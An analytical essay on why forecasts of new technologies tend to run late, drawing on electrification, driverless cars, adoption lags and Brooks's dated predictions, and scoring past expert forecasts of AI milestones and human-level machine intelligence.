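Electric motors supplied only about 0.25% of the power for factory machinery in 1889. David says the share was less than 5% in 1899, when 3% of American homes had electric light, and that both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. By 1929 motors supplied about 78% of factory power.

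The benefits came late too. Devine reports figures showing that output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, but in the 1920s it rose by half.

The timing fits David's explanation, but other things also changed after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue against a purely technological explanation of the surge. Price also explains some of the early delay. In 1891, steam was still cheaper for a large factory because big steam engines were efficient and electricity in large amounts was expensive or unavailable. A factory owner who kept his steam engine may have been making a sensible decision, whether or not he had considered redesigning the building.

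### Coordination

Some technologies, such as digital television, are worth little to one group until other groups adopt them. Each group may wait for the others, which can cause a long delay even when everyone behaves sensibly.

The spread of a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow end. A common formula for it is:

share of adopters = *L* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

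Here *t* is time in years, *L* is the share that will eventually adopt, *b* sets how fast adoption rises, and *a* sets when the rise happens. If *b* is 0.4, for example, adoption takes about eleven years to go from 10% to 90% of its final share.

If firms waited for others to adopt a technology first, adoption would follow a curve like this. It would start slowly, because firms would have few examples to learn from, and speed up as more firms adopted. But Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, point out that economists can also explain the curve by differences between firms. Large firms with skilled staff may adopt first because the technology pays for them sooner. This could produce the same curve without any firm waiting for another, so the curve can't show that coordination caused the delay. Firms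 may even adopt sooner because of one another, if the first to adopt gains an advantage.

Individual cases are better evidence. In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2024 no road would have a special lane for driverless cars that communicate and travel close together. At the start of 2024, he could find no plans anywhere for the equipment such a lane would need. A road authority has little reason to build the lane until many cars can use it, and carmakers have little reason to fit the equipment until there is a lane.

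Software can also spread slowly, even though it needs no new roads. Brooks notes that every computer science graduate student had heard of the free operating system Linux within five years of its start in 1991, yet Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. He says some businesses wait to see how new software works out for other businesses (a coordination problem), while some just don't want to change how they work.

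### Rare hard cases and driverless cars

A machine may do well in ordinary situations long before it can handle unusual ones. Suppose a driverless car needs help once every 10,000 miles. A journalist who takes a 20-mile test ride will almost certainly see no problems, but a fleet that drives a million miles a day will need help 100 times a day. As engineers fix the common problems, the remaining ones are rarer and take more driving to find.

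Driverless cars are the best-known case. Brooks has collected 20 predictions that executives made about them around 2017. Eighteen should have come true by the end of 2025, and Brooks reports that none had. When the predictions were made, most people took "self-driving car" to mean a private car that could take its owner anywhere without help. The companies have since concentrated on taxi services in limited areas.

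Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless taxi service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service and closed Cruise in December 2024.

Waymo has done much better. By the end of 2025 it was carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, and earning about $350 million a year. It planned to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026. In July 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he expected Waymo to succeed. But in May it had stopped using freeways after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars helped cause hours of traffic jams in San Francisco when crowds came to watch fireworks.

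Waymo's main American rival, Amazon's Zoox, operated in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco and was still not really open to the public. Tesla's taxis still had a safety driver on board or following in another car.

Waymo's cars also rely on people. Staff in a control centre can look through a car's cameras and tell the car what to do. The companies do not publish how often this happens, though Brooks says people believe it is every few miles. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

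A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a rare situation can overwhelm this system. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. That had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, their requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked the streets. Waymo said it would change the software to make the cars act more decisively.

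Brooks saw another hard case outside his house. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet on a steep street, and a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks stood in front of the car to stop it hitting the load. A human driver would have seen what was happening and turned round. Brooks thinks the car eventually called for help.

Rare cases are less of an obstacle where mistakes do little harm. A program that recommends films can make a bad suggestion every evening and still be useful. Driverless cars are late partly because of rare cases, and partly because many of the executives who gave early dates had something to sell.

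### Delays to feasibility and delays to diffusion

The planning fallacy and incentives make people predict dates that are too early, but they do not slow the technology itself. They can affect predictions of both the first working machine and its widespread use.

The need for complementary changes mostly delays diffusion. Electric motors worked in factories in the 1880s, but rebuilding the factories around them took until the 1920s. The need for coordination usually delays diffusion too, but it can delay feasibility if several groups must act before the technology works. For example, nobody can test a lane of communicating cars on a public road until someone builds the lane.

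Rare hard cases can delay both a technology's feasibility and its spread. Driverless taxis with remote human help have been feasible for several years, but taxis that manage without human help were still not feasible in mid-2026. For taxis with remote help, hard cases now mainly delay their spread by making each new city more expensive to serve.

Because the surveys asked about feasibility, slow diffusion alone would not make their dates for HLMI wrong.

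### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Economists have measured one part of diffusion, the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They estimate it from how the technology's use there later grew. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 47 years. Fink and colleagues extended this kind of work to 31 technologies, several of them recent, in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

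| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have become much shorter, falling by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented. At that rate, a technology invented a century after another has a lag about two-thirds shorter. Fink and colleagues summarise the change as a fall from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The second figure looks like a slip, because the only two technologies in their data from after 2000 have lags of seven and two years, while the average for everything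 since 1950 is 16 or 17 years.

The lags for the newest technologies are not quite comparable with the others. The study counts 4G from 2009, when a network in Norway opened to customers, but electric cars from 1973, when General Motors had only a prototype. Counting 4G from its first commercial service leaves out its years of development. The data also end in 2023, so the average for 4G excludes any country that gets it later. But lags were already shrinking by about 0.9% a year among technologies invented before 1990, so these problems do not explain the whole trend.

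Solar power and electric cars took about as long as the inventions of the 19th century. The fastest technologies are digital, and 4G also benefited from phone companies' existing masts and customers.

An average over 139 countries is also a poor guide to when the leading ones adopt a technology. Rich countries typically did so 20 to 80 years before the world average. After a technology arrives in a country, it still has to spread there, and developing countries use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as rich countries do.

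### Brooks's case for slow progress

Brooks is the leading advocate of the view that technology takes longer than people think. He began studying AI in 1976 and building humanoid robots in 1992, and one of the companies he founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots.

In his essay on the four time scales of technology, Brooks argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse processes that run at different speeds. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to become a convincing laboratory demonstration, but excitement about it can build in months. Finished software takes twenty years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years.

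The confusion is easiest to fall into just after a breakthrough, when researchers may publish a major improvement every six months. Brooks notes that the rapid progress in neural networks after 2012 came almost seventy years after the first mathematical model of a neuron. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he adds that an idea from his own research, now important for drones and mobile robots, took thirty years to start becoming practical.

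The data on adoption lags support his view of physical technologies such as solar power and electric cars. They fit less well with his claim that technology doesn't spread faster now than it used to, though a technology can reach a country quickly and still take decades to change its economy.

Brooks has also tested his views in public by making dated predictions in 2018. He explains how he scores them in his first annual review (Brooks 2019). He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year, others no earlier than a certain year, and a few not before 2050. Some of the results are below.

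| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Situation by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was expanding from five cities to ten |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo had offered something similar since about 2024, with remote human help |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | The share was under 8.5% in 2025 |
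| Laboratory robot that carries a package from a van into a house | Not before 2025 | No convincing demonstration |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | Between 2022 and 2026 | Both companies had paused their flights |
| A new "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall. Some readers in 2018 thought his forecast for electric cars was absurdly pessimistic, but by 2025 the cars had less than a third of the market share he had said they would not reach before 2027. He had also expected a talking assistant with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and judged that this had not happened.

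In July 2026 he scored seven more predictions, up to eighteen months early, because he thought their outcomes were already clear. He counted six as correct and admitted that the other, about weekly space tourism, was too optimistic.

Brooks's record is good, but the scoring favors him. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" 2028 is wrong only if the event happens before then, so it counts as correct even if the event happens in 2060 or never. Brooks said in 2019, though, that he might mark such predictions as too optimistic if they remained unfulfilled for years.

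Brooks's clearest error in the other direction concerns driverless taxis. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. He did not count this as a failed prediction, because people help the cars remotely and the service is less flexible than an ordinary taxi about where it stops. But in July 2026, when he scored his prediction about 50 cities, he accepted services with remote help. By that standard, his 2032 prediction was probably wrong by about eight years.

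He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by the start of 2026. He puts the average growth rate at 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology.

His longest-range predictions will be harder to score. He does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, or one that understands its own existence before 2050. He has not set a test for either, and he complains that many people think the first already exists.

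## Predictions about AI that have come due

Since the 1950s, researchers have been predicting when machines would match people at particular tasks or at everything, and many of their dates have passed. The most famous early predictions were far too optimistic, while many from the past ten years were too pessimistic, especially about language and mathematics.

### The first AI researchers

In a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell the next year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and computers would be writing music that critics admired. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the talk.

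Simon's best-known prediction was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for many early AI predictions, traced it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines can do everything. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still leaves the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Simon clearly predicted that machines would be technically capable of any work by 1980, and they were not.

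Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation is a vague deadline, but even thirty years would have ended in 1997. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he said the reporter had made the quotation up. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, including that it got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

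The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. This estimate assumed that it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought likely. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that a machine far better than anyone at every intellectual activity would exist by the end of the century. By 1970 his guess was about 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates have passed too, but a prediction made with a little over 50% confidence should fail quite often, so the one from 1965 is a much smaller mark against Good's record than Simon's confident statement is against his.

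Muehlhauser concluded that Simon, Minsky and their most optimistic colleagues had not persuaded most people. Nearly all early publications on AI gave no timescale, and sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write one down. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, argued in public with Minsky and John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, and said he was not at all convinced.

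Michie's 1972 poll also suggests that opinion was divided. Of the respondents, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so about six in ten respondents were too optimistic, but the most popular answer could still be right. The poll came near the end of the period of greatest optimism, which Muehlhauser dates from 1956 to 1973, and a poll ten years earlier might have found more optimists.

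After that, few experts said they expected human-level AI soon. Muehlhauser thinks the AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow jobs. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that expectations were too high again.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Famous quotations are a poor sample of what people predicted. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) instead looked at 95 dated predictions of human-level AI that two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

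Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as coming from experts and 33 as coming from other people. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 (39%) of the others. The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread in much the same way. They concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and that recent predictions might have the same errors as the failed ones.

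One proposed explanation for forecasts of AI in about 20 years is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem important but is too distant to embarrass her during her career. A test of 55 predictions gave little support to the popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 fell within five years of when the forecaster could expect to die.

#### The mistake about experts

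The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, and had counted people as experts if they relied on "expert authority". Some people, including Brooks, Kurzweil and Good, were therefore in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error and said Grace could find it because the data were public.

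Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions differed, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers and futurists gave early dates, and people outside both AI and futurism gave late ones. Every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. The data don't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not arrived.

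#### The comparison with failed predictions

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a separate problem with comparing all predictions with the failed ones. Predictions for the near future come due first, so they are over-represented among the failures.

Suppose thirty people made predictions in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, and each time ten said AI was ten years away, ten said twenty and ten said thirty. By 2012, 60 of the 120 predictions would have failed. Ten-year predictions would make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions, so the failures would look more optimistic than the whole set even though the pattern of predictions had not changed. The failed predictions and the whole set looked the same to Armstrong and Sotala, so early and recent predictions probably followed different patterns.

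AI Impacts also compared old and new predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version of the collection, with 65 predictions left after duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries were removed. People writing before and after 2000 put AI about equally far into the future, except for a group of six predictions from before 1980, all of which put AI less than 30 years away. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

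Even the edited collection is not very diverse. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of its predictions came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

If forecasters keep predicting human-level AI in about 20 or 30 years as decades pass, they may be ignoring what happens in AI. But this can also be reasonable if they think human-level AI needs a discovery that has the same small chance of happening every year, because then the expected wait never gets shorter.

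### The 2016 survey's milestones

Predictions about narrow tasks are easier to score. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about HLMI and also about when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay or winning at poker.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the answers to the 2016 survey with what had happened, then did the same for the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions. The table gives some of his results. His 2016 dates come only from respondents who were asked to name years, so some differ from the combined dates that Grace and colleagues published.

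| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | First achieved, as of mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2021 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
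| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2066 | 2037 | Not yet |

Alexander found that the 2016 respondents had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others. Only one result fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of. They had been confident that AI would already have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, but it had not.

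The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates, and eight of those arrived before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance. Some had been met before the survey began. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents in 2022 expected this to take until 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey closed, when respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

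Alexander's comparison is a little unfair to the 2022 respondents. He scored them less than a year after the survey, before their earliest median date of 2024 had arrived, so he could find dates that were too late but none that were too early. The timing does not excuse their mistakes about things AI could already do.

He suspects that people habitually say easy tasks are about three years away, moderately hard ones five to ten, and very hard ones about fifty, whatever the year. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved back by three years. If he is right, the 2016 respondents may have done well partly because their usual answers happened to match what occurred over the next few years.

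#### Testing earlier and later dates

Levermore (2023) scored the same 2016 predictions in a way that allows a test of whether researchers were too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. He used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Forecasts are scored by the average squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore judged that the researchers had expected about nine milestones to be met by early 2023, and that ten had been.

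| Forecast scored | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' own dates | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | about 0.27 |
| Every wait divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Every wait divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |
| The same dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

Moving all the AI researchers' predicted dates earlier or later would have made them less accurate. A critic in 2016 who thought the researchers were always too optimistic, and so made every predicted wait 50% longer, would have been less accurate than they were.

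A score of 0.21 is not impressive, though, because someone who knew only that about 31% of the milestones would be met, and gave each of them that chance, would have scored the same. Levermore probably understated the researchers' accuracy by rounding their probabilities down. They seem to have judged the general pace well but to have been much less sure which tasks would come first. Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing and coding, and slower at games and robotics.

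The graders also had to make many judgement calls. Alexander counted the history essay as achieved by 2023, while Levermore did not. Alexander counted speech transcription as achieved when he scored the 2016 survey but not when he scored the 2022 one.

#### The question about Go

Respondents gave a median date of about 2034 for AI to beat the best players of the board game Go after playing only as many training games as a top human player has played. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, two months before the survey, but this did not meet the milestone because AlphaGo had trained on far more games. Grace and colleagues told respondents that Lee had probably played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo about 100 million.

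The survey question was about a program that could learn Go from two thousand times fewer games than AlphaGo, so AlphaGo's victory does not make the forecast wrong. In 2023 Alexander listed the milestone as not yet achieved. Respondents who named years gave a median of about 2024, which was too early, but the combined date of 2034 has not arrived.

### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters and specialists took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament in the same year as the much less accurate survey. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. On four questions about AI, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened.

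| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But these four results are not independent. They all depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who didn't expect that would probably get all four wrong. They are better treated as one or two large surprises than as four.

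The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. Since the participants had expected AI advances to come later than they did, a single correction for optimism or pessimism would have made either their AI forecasts or their climate forecasts worse.

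Individual participants also failed to beat a formula that continued existing trends, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Miles Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, found something similar when he scored his own predictions about AI. He did best when he could extend a measured trend and worst when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a field was fashionable. His Brier score was 0.22.

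Alexander cites figures from the forecasting site Metaculus that also suggest AI is harder to predict than other subjects. On 56 questions about AI, the site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened, but by a smaller margin than across all 1,373 questions. He notes that the AI questions may just have been harder.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results with the median forecasts of 421 people, who predicted around the end of 2024 how far AI would get in a year. They were mostly early in their careers and unusually optimistic about progress, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

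| Measure | Latest figure given to forecasters | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
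| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on the research and mathematics tests, too optimistic about software repairs, and too pessimistic about cybersecurity. Their largest error was about revenue, although the starting figure was partly out of date. Epoch AI estimates that revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

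They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI did raise the rating to high.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected it later, so the survey is less useful for deciding who is right about human-level AI. Someone can expect AI to do very well on tests and still think the tests measure little of what matters.

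Other forecasters made similar errors. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that its scenario of very fast progress predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. One of the survey's respondents wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

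The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become more impressive at the speed optimists expect but more useful at the speed sceptics expect. Epoch AI thinks the results largely support this, but the revenue figures are a strong counterexample, because companies' spending on AI rose faster than even this optimistic group had predicted.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

The largest errors in the 2016 survey were about mathematics. In Grace and colleagues' combined answers, the median date for AI to match the best Putnam entrants was about 2050, and the median for proving publishable theorems was about 2060. Respondents in 2022 gave much earlier dates for both, but their date for the theorems was still as late as 2037.

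Epoch AI added a harder tier to FrontierMath after the forecasters made their predictions for 2025. The best score on it was about 5% in July 2025. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. These problems are much harder than the Putnam's, so the same system could probably match the best Putnam entrants, about 24 years before the median date that the 2016 respondents gave for this.

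The theorem milestone had stricter wording, requiring AI to come up with publishable theorems itself and prove them routinely without help. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which Inc. Russia reported, was far harder than a typical publishable result. But the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked on it with Claude, and AI did not come up with the conjecture, which dates from 1859. A strict grader could say that the milestone remains unmet, though AI reached this level of difficulty more than 30 years before the median date.

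In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to show why it is so hard to predict when AI will arrive. They distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can often predict, from progress that needs a new insight. They thought nobody could say when someone would prove the hypothesis, and that its age suggested a proof was not close. Alpöge proved it with Claude's help in 2026.

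### Recent deadlines for general AI

Some predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that came due in the same years were too early. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, had expected AGI by the end of 2025. According to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), he moved the date to 2026 with weeks left in 2025, and gave the next model, Grok 5, a 10% chance of reaching AGI.

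The new deadline is the end of December 2026. Whether he meets it will depend partly on the definition of AGI, since executives at Nvidia and OpenAI already say that it exists. No system can yet do everything people can, including physical work, so if he meant anything close to HLMI, he is almost certain to miss again.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 people who made a dated prediction about AI or automation that had failed by August 2026. Twelve of the predictions date from 2016 or later, and most of those are about cars, jobs, AI agents and AGI. The list contains only failures, but it shows that people kept confidently predicting early dates after the 1960s.

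Some predictions about AI's effect on employment have also failed. In 2020 the World Economic Forum predicted that automation would displace 85 million jobs by 2025. Intelligibberish reports that the Brookings Institution found no evidence of large-scale job losses from AI in developed economies. This is better evidence of how slowly employers reorganise work than of what the technology can do.

### Whether errors about narrow tasks carry over

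Progress on a narrow task can be weak evidence of progress toward human-level AI. Many early researchers thought that a machine able to play great chess would contain the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do almost nothing else. Even if a computer had won the title by 1967, as Simon predicted, human-level AI might have been no closer.

Recent results are better evidence because the same language model can now write essays, repair software and solve mathematics problems. When it improves faster than people expected at all of these, it is more reasonable to suspect that they also underestimated its progress on other tasks.

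But HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. If machines can't do a plumber's job until 2060, HLMI arrives no earlier than 2060, even if they master mathematics in 2026. In 2016, proving theorems had the latest median date of all 32 milestones, only about two years before HLMI, so respondents may have thought it was one of the last things machines would learn. The hardest remaining tasks may instead be ones that the researchers thought were easy. They expected robots to fold laundry within about six years, but Alexander found that robots still could not do it as well as people in 2023.

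It is also unclear whether people who forecast well on short-range questions do so on long-range ones. Levermore found no evidence either way. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and how likely they thought various global catastrophes were by 2100. This is weak evidence about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because many of the 38 questions were about other subjects and the study compared accuracy with views on risk rather than on dates.

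The tournament's superforecasters treated passing tests as very different from having general ability. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that their median date was 2060 for an AI that could pass a long conversation test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a difficult video game. In a later survey, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour, or would transform the economy as much as if it could. They could therefore have dated success on the tests decades too late without needing to change their economic forecast by nearly as much.

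Their answers about the economy may not deserve much trust, though. In the same survey, they gave a median probability of 3.8% to transformative AI by 2070, defined as a rise in world output of more than 15% in a year. They gave only 3% to a rise of that size by 2100, although an event can't be less likely to happen by the later date.

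## Whether digital television is a fair comparison for AI

People who think 2050 is too early for human-level AI often cite missed deadlines such as the one for digital television. Their full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Confident dates for new technology usually slip.
2. The causes of these delays are general, so they affect most new technologies.
3. The same causes affect human-level AI.
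4. Therefore, a date near 2050 is probably too early.

### Whether confident dates usually slip

Digital television is only a mild example of a slipped date. The last main US stations stopped broadcasting in analogue later than the target set in 1997, but earlier than the 15-year plan of 1992 required. In larger collections of forecasts, Fye et al. and Mullins both found that events came later than predicted about as often as they came earlier, though neither could measure the delay for inventions that still don't exist.

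The premise is more convincing for dates that people announced confidently and stood to gain from. Brooks collected executives' predictions about driverless cars, and all 18 that had come due by the end of 2025 had failed.

Most forecasts of dates near 2050 are not this confident. In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a median of 2047 but did not reach 90% probability until 2186. The researchers had already allowed for long delays, so the fact that past technology predictions often ran late is not in itself a reason to move their dates later.

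### Whether the causes of delay are general

Some of the causes of digital television's delay were specific to television. A station could not switch off its analogue signal until nearly all its viewers could receive the digital one, and many of them had to buy new equipment first. A firm can start using an AI model over its existing internet connection, without waiting for its customers or competitors.

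AI developers also started with much of what they needed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could adapt them for training language models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 commentary, adds that vast amounts of text were already digital and that most office work had long been done on computers. Similarly, the web spread quickly in the 1990s because many people already had a computer, a modem and a telephone line. By contrast, almost every American home in 1997 had a television that could not receive digital broadcasts on its own.

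Other causes of delay don't depend on special equipment. People can be too optimistic about any project, and those with investors can gain from naming an early date. Rare hard cases cause trouble for any machine that has to work unsupervised. But the strength of these causes varies so much that knowing they exist gives little idea of how long a delay will be. In Fink and colleagues' data, rail freight took an average of 75 years to reach a country, while the internet took six.

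AI could also face a kind of delay that television did not. Congress set deadlines to make broadcasters hurry, but some AI developers now say they want to slow down. Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical, because nobody outside the company can check the original date and its products still came out on schedule. A six-week delay would hardly change a forecast for 2050, but a government-required pause of several years could delay the first human-level AI as well as its spread.

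### Whether the same causes affect human-level AI

Digital television already worked when the FCC chose 2006 as its target year, so most of the later delay was in adoption. Most forecasts of human-level AI are about when it will be feasible, not when it will be widely used. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine in 2049 that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but employers don't use it widely until 2070. A forecast of HLMI by 2050 would still be right.

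This is a serious problem for the comparison, but it does not apply to every forecast, because some definitions make diffusion part of the milestone. Cotra's transformative AI has to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, which could hardly happen if few firms used it. The Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues forecast, requires that a leading AI company already depends on AI for its coding. A prediction that AI will have replaced most workers by 2050 is also a prediction about diffusion, so the record of television and electricity is relevant to it.

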